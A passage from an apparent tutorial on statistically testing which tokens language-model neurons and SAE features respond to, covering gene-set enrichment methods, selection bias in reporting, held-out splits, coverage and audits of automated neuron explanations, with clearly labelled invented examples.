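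The result also depends on the cutoff for the list, because a token just below it counts the same as one that doesn't activate the neuron. *Comparing gene set analysis methods on single-nucleotide polymorphism data* deals with this by repeating Fisher's test at four cutoffs. Even so, an overlap test can miss a weak effect shared by many members of a set. In muscle from people with diabetes, a group of genes involved in energy production is about 20% less active on average. Subramanian and colleagues report that an overlap test did not detect this (p = 0.08), while their method did (p = 0.008).

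Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied SAE features of Geneformer, a model whose tokens are genes. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested their overlap with gene sets from five databases, using Fisher's test with Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Of 82,525 features, 52.4% matched at least one set. The features that matched had about eight matching sets on average, probably in part because the databases' sets overlap.

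This is close to a test of the tokens a feature fires on, but average activation doesn't measure how often the feature fires on a gene compared with its base rate. A match with a gene set also supports only a limited interpretation. Kendiukhov examined 48 genes that control other genes, using cells in which researchers had suppressed each one. The features that responded matched the suppressed gene's known targets for only three of the 48. He concludes that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together, but little about which genes control which.

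### The running sum

The second method, *gene set enrichment analysis* (GSEA), uses the full ranking and needs no cutoff. It moves down the ranking from the top and keeps a running sum. If the ranking has m tokens and s of them are in the set, each member adds 1/s and each non-member subtracts 1/(m − s), so the sum ends at zero. The *enrichment score* is the sum's value where it is farthest from zero. It is positive if members are concentrated near the top and negative if they are concentrated near the bottom.

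Here is the calculation for ten tokens from the invented text and the set of past-tense verbs. It ranks the tokens by the base-2 logarithm of the smoothed enrichment ratio, so a score of zero means the neuron fires on the token about as often as expected.

| Rank | Token | Score | In the set? | Running sum, equal steps | Running sum, weighted steps |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | " ruled" | 5.2 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.34 |
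| 2 | " testified" | 4.9 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3 | " sued" | 4.7 | Yes | **0.75** | **0.97** |
| 4 | " court" | 4.6 | No | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 5 | " judge" | 3.1 | No | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 6 | " tribunal" | 2.0 | No | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 7 | " the" | 0.6 | No | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 8 | " walked" | −0.4 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 | " garden" | −1.0 | No | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | " blue" | −1.3 | No | 0 | 0 |

With equal steps, the enrichment score is 0.75. To get a p-value, we can shuffle which tokens belong to the set and see how often the score is at least as high. The four members can occupy the ten ranks in 210 ways, and ten of these give a score of 0.75 or more. In seven of the ten, members hold all of the top three ranks. In the other three, members hold four of the top five ranks and the non-member is first, second or third. The p-value is 10 / 210, or 0.048. Subramanian and colleagues compare a positive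 score only with the positive scores from the shuffles, which would roughly double the p-value.

Longer rankings have too many arrangements to list, so researchers usually take a random sample of about 1,000. Keller, Backes and Lenhof (2007), in *Computation of significance scores of unweighted Gene Set Enrichment Analyses*, count the arrangements exactly instead. Their algorithm tracks how many ways the sum can reach each value at each rank. They tested 6,428 gene sets on lung cancer data and found that about 300 would have had a p-value of zero with 1,000 random arrangements, even though the strength of the evidence for them differed enormously. The algorithm works only with equal steps.

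With equal steps, a set bunched in the middle of the ranking can also score highly. Subramanian and colleagues give an example with a p-value of 0.023. They therefore weighted each member's step by the size of its score, divided by the total for all members, and the p-value rose to 0.54. In the table above, weighting makes " walked" count for very little.

The members at or before the sum's peak form the *leading-edge subset*, which shows where the enrichment comes from. Here it is " ruled", " testified" and " sued". All three are past-tense verbs, but they are also legal words, as are the next three tokens in the ranking. The neuron fires less often than expected on " walked", a past-tense verb with no legal meaning. The neuron therefore probably responds to legal vocabulary, even though the set that passed the test was defined by grammar.

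### Token set enrichment analysis

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the running sum to a language model and called the method *token set enrichment analysis*. They ranked the vocabulary by each SAE feature's direct effect on the next-token scores, so their results concern the tokens a feature promotes rather than the tokens it fires on. Gurnee and colleagues had already applied their automatic labels to neurons' output weights as well as to activations. They found, for example, a neuron that promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years.

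Bloom and Lin studied features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using sets based on spelling, part of speech and common first names.

| Set | Size |
|---|---:|
| Starts with a space | 33,135 |
| Starts with a capital letter | 16,777 |
| All capitals | 2,775 |
| Past participles | 2,007 |
| "-ing" verb forms | 1,873 |
| All digits | 1,691 |
| Punctuation | 529 |
| Base-form verbs | 413 |
| Boys' names | 300 |
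| Girls' names | 300 |
| Past-tense verbs | 216 |

To keep the plots manageable, they included only the 5,000 features with the most skewed effects, meaning those that promote some tokens much more strongly than they affect most others. This is a reasonable way to find features that promote a distinct group of tokens, but it leaves out features that mainly suppress tokens, and the results can't show how common any kind of feature is in the whole layer.

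The test improved on the usual description of feature 89. The feature's top promoted tokens suggested that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but its high score for the all-capitals set suggested a broader pattern. A plot of its effects confirmed that it promotes many kinds of all-capitals tokens. The highest score for any verb set was feature 5382's score for "-ing" forms. The test found this feature even though the software that sorted tokens by part of speech had wrongly included in the set " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the feature does not promote.

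Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles. Many English verbs use the same form for both, as in "walked" and "has walked", so the two results largely overlap. To separate them, a researcher would have to compare verbs whose forms differ, such as "saw" and "seen".

Feature 2896 was more misleading. It scored highly for boys' names but not for girls' names, which suggested that it promotes male names. But the tokens it promoted most included titles such as "Mr" and were not mainly common boys' names, while the tokens it suppressed most were strongly associated with women. It often seemed to fire on punctuation after "he" or "his". The feature seems related to gender, but "promotes boys' names" is a poor description of it.

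Bloom and Lin left out two steps of the genetic method. They didn't calculate p-values, because they thought that level of rigour was inappropriate for such early work, or the false discovery rate, because they were short of time. Instead, they labelled the three highest-scoring features for each set and inspected some of them. This is a sound way to find examples, but it doesn't show how high a score must be to count as evidence.

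Scores for sets of different sizes are also hard to compare, because small sets get higher scores by chance. With equal steps, a random set of 300 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary scores about 0.05 above or below zero on average, compared with about 0.008 for a random set of 33,135. GSEA corrects for this by dividing each score by the average score from the shuffles.

To run the test at scale, Bloom and Lin recommend compiling a long list of sets, testing every feature against every set, and estimating the false discovery rate across all the tests. They would then show the significant sets next to each feature's other information, and perhaps give them to a language model that writes descriptions. The open-source library SAELens includes code for the test. *SAE tutorial* (이게될까, 2024) uses it and adds sets such as decades and positive and negative words, but still plots scores without p-values.

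### Applying the running sum to firing ratios

To test the tokens a neuron fires on, we can keep the running sum and replace the effect on predictions with a score based on firing counts. The logarithm of the smoothed ratio works well because it keeps rare tokens that score high by chance away from the top of the ranking. The conservative log ratio does that too, but it discards weak preferences that a set test can add up across tokens.

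1. Write down the sets and a minimum occurrence count before looking at any firings.
2. Calculate each remaining token's smoothed log ratio and rank the tokens by it.
3. Calculate the weighted running sum for each set.
4. Swap the activations between documents or shift them within documents, recalculate every ratio and every running sum, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Divide each score by its average in the shuffles, then correct for all the sets and neurons tested.

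The fourth step differs from the ten-token example, which shuffled set membership. Some programs, such as Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.gsea_prerank_tool*, accept a ready-made ranking. A program that has only the ranking can't shuffle the activations, so it has to compare the set with random sets of the same size. Subramanian and colleagues warn that this ignores correlations between genes and can produce false positives. The same applies to tokens, because the scores of words on one topic tend to rise and fall together. A set of fishing words can therefore look enriched compared with random words from unrelated documents.

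A thousand shuffles are enough for 20 sets and one neuron. For hundreds of neurons, recording only the highest normalised score in each shuffle is more practical, as in the best-score method for single tokens.

### When one token carries the set

A quicker alternative is to add up the counts for all members and test the set as if it were one token, as with the 50 verbs above. The most frequent members then dominate the result. Suppose a set of ten determiners occurs 80,000 times in the invented text, including 50,000 occurrences of " the". The neuron fires 750 times on " the" and 300 times on the other nine, which is exactly their base rate. It therefore fires 1,050 times on the set, more than nine standard deviations above the expected 800, but the whole excess comes from " the".

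Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found a similar problem in Llama 3 8B. They used classifiers to find groups of SAE features that identify each part of speech, and some groups were much smaller than others. When the determiner in the test sentences was always "the", the determiner group showed only one pattern of activity. It showed more patterns only when the sentences had other determiners or none. They concluded that a small group mainly reflects how few different words a category has, and isn't direct evidence that the model represents the category itself.

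Bondielli and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave each word a random part of speech and trained the classifier again. It reached 54% accuracy with the random categories, compared with 88% with the real ones. They conclude that the identity of individual words plays a minor role, but 54% is high enough that any test of a set of tokens should include a similar control.

The running sum counts each token type once, however often it occurs, but a single extreme score can still dominate the sum when the steps are weighted. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* mentions the median and the sign test as more robust alternatives. A sign test checks whether more tokens in the set than expected have scores above zero. A simpler check is to remove the token that contributes most and repeat the test. If the set is no longer enriched, it is better to report that token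 instead of the set.

### Overlapping sets and sets chosen afterwards

When two sets of tokens overlap, a feature's real preference for one can make the other significant too. Every all-capitals token, for example, also starts with a capital letter. If a feature ranked all 2,775 of Bloom and Lin's all-capitals tokens first and the rest of the vocabulary in random order, the set of 16,777 capitalised tokens would have a score of at least 2,775 / 16,777, or 0.17. That is about 20 times the average for a random set of the same size, even though the feature has no preference for tokens such as "Token". Testing the other 14,002 capitalised tokens separately would reveal that lack of preference.

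Leading-edge subsets can show the same problem in sets that overlap only partly. Subramanian and colleagues compared cancer cells with and without mutations in the gene p53. They found one significant set and two that narrowly missed the threshold, each representing a different signalling pathway. The leading edges had 16, 11 and 13 genes, and the same four genes appeared in all three, so the three results pointed to one shared component.

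A set test can detect only the sets in its library. If the library contains only grammatical categories, a neuron for legal vocabulary may be labelled with whichever category happens to include enough legal words, or it may get no label. Adding a set chosen to fit the neuron's top tokens and then testing it on the same ranking is circular. If a researcher picked any ten of the neuron's 250 significant tokens and called them a set, an overlap test would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, even if the ten had nothing else in common.

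A researcher can take a set from data if they test it on different data. Subramanian and colleagues took the 100 genes most associated with poor outcomes in one of two lung cancer studies and tested them as a set against the full ranking of genes from the other. The set was strongly enriched (p < 0.001), although only 12 of its genes were in the other study's top 100. A researcher could likewise take a neuron's top tokens from one text and test them as a set against the full ranking of tokens from another.

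This solution doesn't work for promoted tokens, because their ranking comes from the model's weights and is the same for any text. Bloom and Lin suggest that a language model could propose new sets after looking through the tokens that features promote. That could produce a much better library than spelling rules and name lists, but a set proposed from one feature's ranking has to be tested on other features.

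## Reporting tokens without passing off a selection as a finding

Published descriptions of neurons can contain a milder form of the same circularity. Every number is correct, but the researcher picked the neurons, tokens, threshold, text or label after seeing the results, and readers assume the chosen case is typical.

### Which neurons appear in the paper

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and 60 of them clearly prefer certain tokens. If a paper prints the token lists for only its five clearest neurons, readers may well assume that the other 507 look similar. A random sample of 20 neurons would include only two or three of the 60 on average. Enkhbayar says that picking features that "look interpretable" is common in the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, warns that cherry-picked results don't show that anyone understands a neuron.

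Hand-picked examples are still useful if the author labels them as hand-picked, because they can show how a method works on a case that is easy to check. Bricken and colleagues studied four SAE features in detail, including one for Arabic script, and described them as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They then examined separately how interpretable the rest were.

For that second analysis, one of the authors scored a random set of features and neurons blind. Many neurons look consistent only in their strongest examples, so the team divided each activation range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly across them. The annotator scored each interval out of 14. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

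The sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. It also excluded 168 features that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, so the result describes about 89% of the 4,096 features. Because the paper gives these numbers, readers can allow for the exclusions. Even if all 460 excluded features had scored zero, the typical feature would probably still have scored well above the typical neuron.

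Readers should check how many neurons the author tested and how the author chose both those neurons and the ones on display. Enkhbayar selected about 25% of the features tested, but tested only the 512 most active, which are less than 2% of the SAE's features.

### Why selected ratios are too high

Choosing tokens for their high ratios makes those ratios overestimates. Take 1,000 token types that are unrelated to a neuron with a base rate of 1%, and suppose each occurs 20 times. The expected number of firings on each is 0.2, so two firings give a ratio of 10. The probability of two or more is

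1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.017.

About 17 of the 1,000 will therefore have a ratio of 10 or more by chance. Together they will have about 35 firings, and their average ratio will be 10.3. In a second text of the same size, we expect those 17 tokens to have 3.4 firings in total, a ratio of 1, and about 14 of them to have none.

The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, with tokens that really are overrepresented when the neuron fires. The table shows what to expect for tokens with 20 occurrences if the researcher reports only ratios of 10 or more.

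| True ratio | Chance of being reported | Average reported ratio | Expected ratio in new text |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.7% | 10.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 26% | 11.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 61% | 14.2 | 10 |
| 30 | 99% | 30.2 | 30 |

A token with a true ratio of 5 gets into the report only when chance has at least doubled its ratio. A token with a true ratio of 30 almost always gets in, so selection hardly changes its average reported ratio. Selection inflates reported ratios most for tokens with few occurrences and a true ratio near or below the cutoff.

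Correcting for multiple comparisons keeps unrelated tokens off the list, but it doesn't make the listed ratios accurate and can make them less accurate. A token with 20 occurrences needs five firings to pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so every such token that passes has a measured ratio of at least 25. If the true ratio is 10, about 4% of these tokens pass, and their measured ratios average about 27.

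Neuroscientists have had the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2009 paper on correlations between brain activity and behaviour that were spuriously large because researchers used the same data to select brain regions and to measure the correlations.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a search can mislead when a researcher looks through a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron. They studied vision models, but one of their measures, recall, is the same as a token's firing rate. If the examples are independent, then with probability 1 − δ the measured firing rates of all m tokens searched are within

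√[ln(2m / δ) / (2n)]

of their true values, where n is each token's occurrence count. For " court", with 400 occurrences and δ = 0.05, the margin is 7 percentage points if the researcher chose the token in advance and 13 if they searched 20,000 types. The measured rate of 30% then supports a ratio of at least 17, slightly less than the 20 from the exact interval in the conservative log ratio. For a token with 20 occurrences, the margin after a search is 58 points, which is too wide to be useful.

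A ratio is more trustworthy if researchers measure it on held-out text, which they didn't use to choose the tokens, or if they report a lower bound that accounts for the search over tokens.

### Thresholds and texts chosen afterwards

The firing threshold and the reference text can change a ratio more than chance does. In the earlier examples, a higher threshold raised the ratio for " court" from 30 to 150 but discarded nine tenths of the neuron's firings. Using legal documents as the reference text lowered the ratio for " pursuant" from 13 to 1. A researcher who tries several settings and reports only the most striking result can therefore produce a strong result from ordinary data.

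Trying several settings also adds comparisons that a correction for 20,000 tokens doesn't cover. Five thresholds and three texts give 15 tables. If each table has a 5% chance of containing a false positive and the tables are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one does. Tables for the same neuron overlap, so the true figure is lower, but probably still well above 5%. This can happen without any dishonesty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and got different results.

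The corpus also determines which neurons a researcher can describe. A feature that never fires in a collection of legal documents, for example, is left out of any average calculated on that collection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automatically written descriptions of SAE features, notes that the number of features it could evaluate depended on the corpus, and calls this a small selection bias.

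This kind of selection is hard to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that show which changes to an input would have changed a model's decision. It finds that cherry-picking can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even to a checker with extensive access. Rerunning published code can confirm that certain settings produce the printed list, but it can't show how many other settings the researcher tried. The paper concludes that constraints set in advance are more reliable than checks on the result.

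A dated plan is the best evidence that an author chose the threshold and texts before seeing the token list. Without one, readers can check whether the author reports results for other thresholds and texts, and whether the reasons for choosing the main threshold and texts would have made sense beforehand.

### How a neuron's theme changed with the dataset

The best-known example of a misleading choice of text is a BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021. Its top sentences were about songs in one dataset and historical events in another. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently labeled the neuron and found nothing in the data to contradict the label.

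The study found the same effect for linear combinations of activations as for single neurons, and an SAE computes its features' activations from such combinations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. Each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, and BERT tends to place similar sentences close together in its activation space. The sentences that rank highest for almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

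*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a problem for neurons that promote one particular next token, because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. The paper also used The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and reported how many of these each neuron's top examples came from, which was always at least two. That is better than one, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron would have passed the same check if its top examples had included both songs and history. Reporting each token's ratio separately for each source is more informative.

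Later studies have tested the same concern on newer models without repeating the BERT experiment. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took SAE features from Gemma 3 27B whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning, and checked whether they still fired when the same sentence was in another language. The features failed to fire up to four times as often on Serbian translations as on English paraphrases, and nothing in the labels indicated this.

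Karne points out that part of that gap comes from selection. The study included a feature only if it fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase of a sentence. This favours features that also fire on rewordings in those two languages, so the fourfold difference is an upper bound. The study also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired earlier in the Serbian version counted as a miss. A second comparison avoids the selection problem, because Karne used neither of Serbian's two alphabets to choose the features. Misses were up to 1.35 times as frequent on the Cyrillic version as on the Latin one, although the two differ only in script.

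*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a related problem in Gemma 2 models, where features for recognising whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

A list of neurons can also depend on the dataset. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that a few neurons indicate when a model is making up an answer. They trained a classifier on the activity of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that removes most neurons from the calculation. The classifier kept ten neurons for trivia questions, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions from web searches.

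The classifiers worked on new questions from the same datasets, although only modestly well on the web questions. But no neuron was on all three lists. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, while the biomedical and web lists shared none. The lists also changed when the researchers resampled the training data, and 19 of the 22 selections were strongly correlated with at least one neuron that the classifier left out. The neurons on each list carry information about made-up answers, but the classifiers could probably have used others instead.

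Writing a label is another choice, and a short phrase usually implies more than a list of tokens can support. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* made five random draws of 10 text sequences from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and had a language model write a new description for each draw. Printing several of these descriptions shows readers how much the wording depends on the examples. For the invented neuron, "fires more often on ' court' than on most tokens in this text" is a safe label, while "detects courts of law" is a hypothesis that needs the predictive and causal checks in the next section.

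### A procedure for selecting and reporting tokens

The following steps prevent most of these problems.

1. Before looking at any tokens, write down the threshold, reference text, minimum occurrence count, test, correction, ordering rule (including ties) and maximum list length.
2. Divide the documents at random into two halves, and record the random seed.
3. Choose and order the tokens using only the first half.
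4. Calculate the ratios to report using only the second half, including its own base rate.
5. Draw the neurons to display at random, and label any hand-picked ones.
6. State how many neurons were tested and how many had no enriched tokens.
7. Publish the full table of counts.

A simple rule can prevent selection. When two native speakers corrected the same paraphrase differently, Karne chose between the corrections by whether the sentence's index number was even or odd. Karne fixed this rule before looking at any corrections, so it couldn't favour either outcome.

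The researcher has to split the data by document because the neuron's firings cluster. All 12 firings on the surname are in one document. If the researcher assigned individual positions to the two halves at random, each half would get about six of those firings, and the surname would appear to replicate with a ratio of about 30 in both. Copies of a document and chapters of the same book should also stay in the same half.

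The table shows one possible split of the invented text by document. Each half has 500,000 positions and 5,000 firings.

| Token | First half: firings / occurrences | Ratio | Second half: firings / occurrences | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " court" | 66 / 210 | 31 | 54 / 190 | 28 |
| " the" | 385 / 25,100 | 1.5 | 365 / 24,900 | 1.5 |
| The surname | 12 / 27 | 44 | 0 / 13 | 0 |
| " tribunal" | 2 / 2 | 100 | 1 / 1 | 100 |

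A researcher using Fisher's test on the first half would select the surname, but the surname's ratio in the second half is zero, while the ratio for " court" stays close to 30. If the surname's main document had been in the second half instead, the researcher would never have selected the surname.

Splitting the text makes rare tokens harder to find. " tribunal" has only two occurrences in the first half and a p-value of 0.0001, so it fails the Bonferroni cutoff. A split has a one-in-eight chance of putting all three occurrences in the first half. " tribunal" would then pass, but the second half would have no occurrences left to measure. Collecting more text solves this problem. Repeating the split until " tribunal" passes would bring back the selection that the split was meant to remove.

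Running the test on all 512 neurons gives the exact number that have enriched tokens in that text, but readers also need to see what an ordinary neuron's list looks like. A random sample of neurons shows them this, as long as it includes any empty lists. Hand-picked neurons can go in a separate figure with a caption that explains why the author chose them.

The full table covers 10.24 million possible pairs of neuron and token, but the author needs to store only the pairs with at least one firing, along with each token's occurrence count and each neuron's total firings. Readers can then recalculate the ratios, apply a different correction or look up a token that isn't on the printed list. Separate tables for the two halves also let them check the selection.

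### Two write-ups of the same neuron

Here is a misleading description based on the original table of counts.

> This neuron detects courts of law. It is 100 times as likely to fire on " tribunal" as on an average token, and 30 times as likely to fire on " court" and on the surname of a person in a court case (both p < 10⁻¹⁴).

The numbers are all correct, but " tribunal" occurs only three times, and the description leaves out about 60 unrelated types with the same ratio of 100. The surname's firings all come from one document, so its p-value is meaningless. Readers also can't tell that 98.8% of the neuron's firings are on tokens other than " court", that much of the effect comes from the documents' topic, or how the author chose this neuron.

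A sound description is longer but still fits in a paragraph. The figures that don't appear in the earlier tables are also invented.

> This neuron is one of 20 drawn at random from the 512 in its layer; 452 of the 512 had no enriched tokens. It fires (activation above zero) on 1% of positions in a mixed collection of 1,000 documents. In half of the documents, 90 of 20,000 token types counted as enriched under a rule fixed in advance, which used Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction for all neurons and tokens. The 20 listed here account for 9% of the neuron's firings in the other half. In that second half, the neuron fired on 54 of 190 occurrences of " court", or 28 times its base rate (95% interval from resampling documents: 20 to 37). Within documents of the same type, the ratio was about 3, so much of the preference reflects legal text in general. One listed token, a surname,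 had no firings in the second half. The supplement contains all the counts.

The second version keeps the surname on the list and reports that it failed. Removing the surname after seeing the second half would be another selection, and would make the remaining tokens look more reliable than the rule that chose them.

### What every report should state

- The model, layer and neuron, how the author chose the neuron, how many neurons they tested and how many had no enriched tokens.
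- The firing threshold and the base rate.
- The source and size of the reference text, the number of documents, and any positions or tokens left out.
- The null model, the test, and the number of comparisons in the correction.
- The text used to choose the tokens and the text used to measure them.
- The ordering rule and the number of tokens that passed, as in "20 of 90".
- Each token's firings, occurrences, number of documents and ratio, with an interval.
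- The list's coverage, which is the share of the neuron's firings that the listed tokens account for.
- Who or what wrote the label, and from which examples.
- Where to find the full table.

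## Checking the tokens on new text and by intervention

A ratio of 28 in the second half of the documents is good evidence that the neuron's preference for " court" wasn't an accident of the first half. But it doesn't show how much of the neuron's firing the listed tokens account for, how well they predict its activation in new contexts, or whether the neuron affects the model's output.

### Coverage

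*Coverage* is the share of a neuron's firings that the listed tokens account for. The neuron fires on 30% of the occurrences of " court", but the token's coverage is only 1.2%. If we use a token to predict firing, the neuron's firing rate on that token is the prediction's *precision* (the share of predicted firings that happen), and the token's coverage is the *recall* (the share of actual firings that are predicted).

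| Reported tokens | Firings | Coverage | Coverage expected by chance | Firing rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| " court" | 120 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 30% |
| The surname | 12 | 0.12% | 0.004% | 30% |
| " tribunal" | 3 | 0.03% | 0.0003% | 100% |
| " the" | 750 | 7.5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| All four | 885 | 8.85% | 5.04% | 1.8% |

A token's coverage is its enrichment ratio multiplied by its share of the text, which for " court" is 30 × 0.04% = 1.2%. A rare token can't cover much. Even if the neuron fired on all 400 occurrences of " court", they would be only 4% of its firings.

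Adding common tokens raises coverage but usually lowers precision. The three tokens other than " the" cover 1.35% of firings, and the neuron fires on 30% of their occurrences. Adding " the" raises coverage to 8.85% but lowers the combined firing rate to 1.8%. We would expect most of the added coverage by chance, since " the" makes up 5% of the text.

For this neuron, the type of document matters more than any listed token. Legal documents make up 4% of the text but contain 5,200 of the 10,000 firings, or 52%. A description that mentions legal text therefore covers far more of the neuron's behaviour than one that mentions only " court".

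Coverage can also weight each firing by its strength. If the activation were 10 on " court" and 1 on everything else, " court" would account for 1,200 of a total activation of 11,080, or 10.8%. The weighted and unweighted figures are both worth reporting if they differ this much.

### Predicting activation from the token alone

A *token lookup table* uses token counts to predict a neuron's activation. A researcher averages the neuron's activation over all occurrences of each token in one text, then predicts that average wherever the token appears in another text. If firing counts as 1 and not firing as 0, each average is the token's firing rate.

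*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used such a table as a baseline for explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, it used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

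*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, describes a comparison of GPT-4's usual explanations with the lookup table and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. The scores were generally low and fell with depth. In layer 10, GPT-4's explanations averaged only 0.147, even on a test that included the neurons' strongest examples. The lookup table is a useful baseline because it ignores context. If an explanation doesn't score higher than the table, the comparison gives no evidence that it captures more than the neuron's average response to each token.

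A token can have a high enrichment ratio and still predict a neuron's firing poorly. If a table predicted a 30% chance of firing on " court" and the same low chance on every other token, its predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with the invented neuron's firing. This is the square root of 0.34%, the share of the variation in firing that " court" explains.

The table needs to be tested on new documents, because reusing the text it was built from would make it look better than it is. In that text, the 60 or so token types that occur once and happen to coincide with a firing would explain another 0.6% of the variation, more than " court" does, but this gain would not carry over to new text. Good predictions on new text still don't show that training produced the preference, since neurons in randomised networks can also have stable preferences for tokens.

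In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested a similar table on every neuron in a six-layer model. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages with the strongest activations, built the table from ten and tested it on the other ten. A neuron counted as firing if its activation was above half its maximum. They compared the table with one that also required the five preceding tokens to match, and with their own method, N2G.

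| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Token and five preceding tokens | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

N2G starts at the token with the highest activation in a passage and adds preceding tokens until the activation reaches half its original value. It then replaces each context token with filler to see which ones affect the activation, and tries likely substitutes for those that do. This produces patterns that specify a token and the context in which the neuron fires on it.

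This lookup table stored each token's highest activation, whereas Bills and colleagues stored the average. After a single strong firing on a token, the table predicts a firing every time that token appears, which raises recall and lowers precision. For the invented neuron, such a table could predict a firing on all 400 occurrences of " court" and be right on 120 of them. The test passages were also among each neuron's strongest examples, so the recall figures probably overstate how well the table would do on ordinary text. But the fall in precision from 0.45 to 0.20 suggests that tokens alone become less informative in later layers.

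Foote and colleagues also found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens, but only when they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text. An enrichment test for this neuron would return whichever tokens tend to occur in repeated phrases. The list could be statistically sound without showing that the neuron responds to repetition.

### An audit of GPT-4's explanations

A written label implies predictions about words that the researcher may never have checked. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions for 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI project. These 300 were among the top 0.6% of all the explanations.

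To check precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron's activation was above zero. To check recall, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed incorrect or ambiguous ones.

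Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Explanations paired with random neurons had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.00, compared with 0.56 for the real pairs. The explanations were therefore informative, but far from complete or exact. These figures come from specially constructed tests, so they aren't estimates of precision and coverage in ordinary text.

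An explanation could score above 0.8 and still be this inaccurate because the original score used only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in the sample. If a proportion p of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

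1 − (1 − p)⁵,

or about 0.5% if p is one in a thousand. A full table of counts would show the error immediately, because it would list the occurrences of "2001" with no firings.

The audit also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. Suppose the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Huang and colleagues would replace selected neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. They chose neurons by GPT-4's explanations, by how much more strongly the neurons activated on relevant tokens than on others, or at random.

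On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as random ones, while those chosen by their activation on relevant tokens did far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. This is encouraging for enrichment tests, which use similar information, although the researchers measured the activations on the same inputs they used for the intervention. The result also applies only to large groups of neurons. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

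### Judging labels beyond the strongest examples

One remedy for the sampling problem is to test explanations on weak activations as well as strong ones. EleutherAI, a research organisation, draws examples across the deciles of a feature's activations and adds 20 random passages where the feature doesn't fire. A language model then judges which passages contain the feature.

Human judgements are harder to collect in large numbers. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR, a computer-vision conference, 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues reduce the number needed to test explanations of neurons in image models. They use a model to choose the most informative images to show human raters, a form of *importance sampling*. This cut the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. They also combine the ratings using a statistical model that allows for raters' mistakes, which cut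 the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together, the two methods cut the total number of ratings needed by a factor of about 40.

Importance sampling picks informative cases more often than uniform random sampling would, then reduces each case's weight in proportion to how much more likely it was to be picked. Without that correction, a sample full of top activations would make a label look too accurate.

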